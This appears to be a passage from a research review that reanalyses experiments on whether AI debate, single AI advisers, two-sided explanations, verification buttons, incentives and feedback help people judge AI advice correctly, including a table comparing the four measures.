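The improvement after debate is partly due to a low starting point. The researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, yet the debate group began at 41% accuracy. Guessing after the debate would have raised accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, and with that many, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing (p of about 0.18). The final gap in accuracy between debate and the single adviser is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 points.

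Other judges provide stronger evidence. When Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% of judgements made after the debate were correct, which is clearly better than guessing. The discussion did not improve accuracy. Voting gave the highest accuracy, but the votes reused the same judgements, so they don't independently confirm that debate works. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were more accurate, and were right 74% of the time.

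The single adviser's failure matches the result of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students were right on 51% of the final questions before talking to an assistant and 47% afterwards. In both experiments, the model argued equally well for true and false answers, so people gained from good advice about as much as they lost from bad advice. An ordinary chatbot is meant to answer correctly, so its users should do better, but when it is wrong they usually hear only the case for the wrong answer.

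Debate takes more reading than a single answer. Judges had to read up to 600 words to choose between two claims, and they still chose wrongly about 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that debate doesn't reliably help when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Results were mixed when AI models replaced the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not quite significant.

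### Four measures compared

The earlier experiments on two-sided explanations, ways to verify answers, incentives and feedback measured different things, so their effects can't be ranked on one scale:

| Measure | Wrong answers | Right answers | Cost to the user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | Acceptance fell from 54% to 47% | Acceptance rose from 60% to 68% | Up to 500 words to read | Weak: about 24 people per group |
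| Button to verify a claim (Liao and Sundar) | Trust fell among people who clicked | Not tested | A click and more reading | Moderate for trust: 477 people, but no measure of acceptance |
| Rewards and penalties (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Correct final answers rose by 5 to 7 points when nearly all advice was wrong | Not tested | More effort, and money lost on errors | Fairly strong for bad advice: three experiments |
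| Being told the correct answers (Jones and colleagues) | After a bad record, success of false arguments fell from 48% to 21%; after a good record, it rose from 38% to 67% | Not tested on the final question | Someone must know the answers | Fairly strong for short sessions: 420 students |

Only the two-sided explanation has reliance figures for both right and wrong answers, and the evidence for it is the weakest. The other measures could have made people reject more right answers, and the experiments would not have shown it.

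Financial incentives seem to have worked by changing how people used the advice. In the last two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, incentives improved accuracy among people who had AI advice but not among people without it. If the incentives had only made people try harder to remember the films, both groups should have improved. Greater caution toward the advice might lead people to give fewer correct answers if the advice were usually right.
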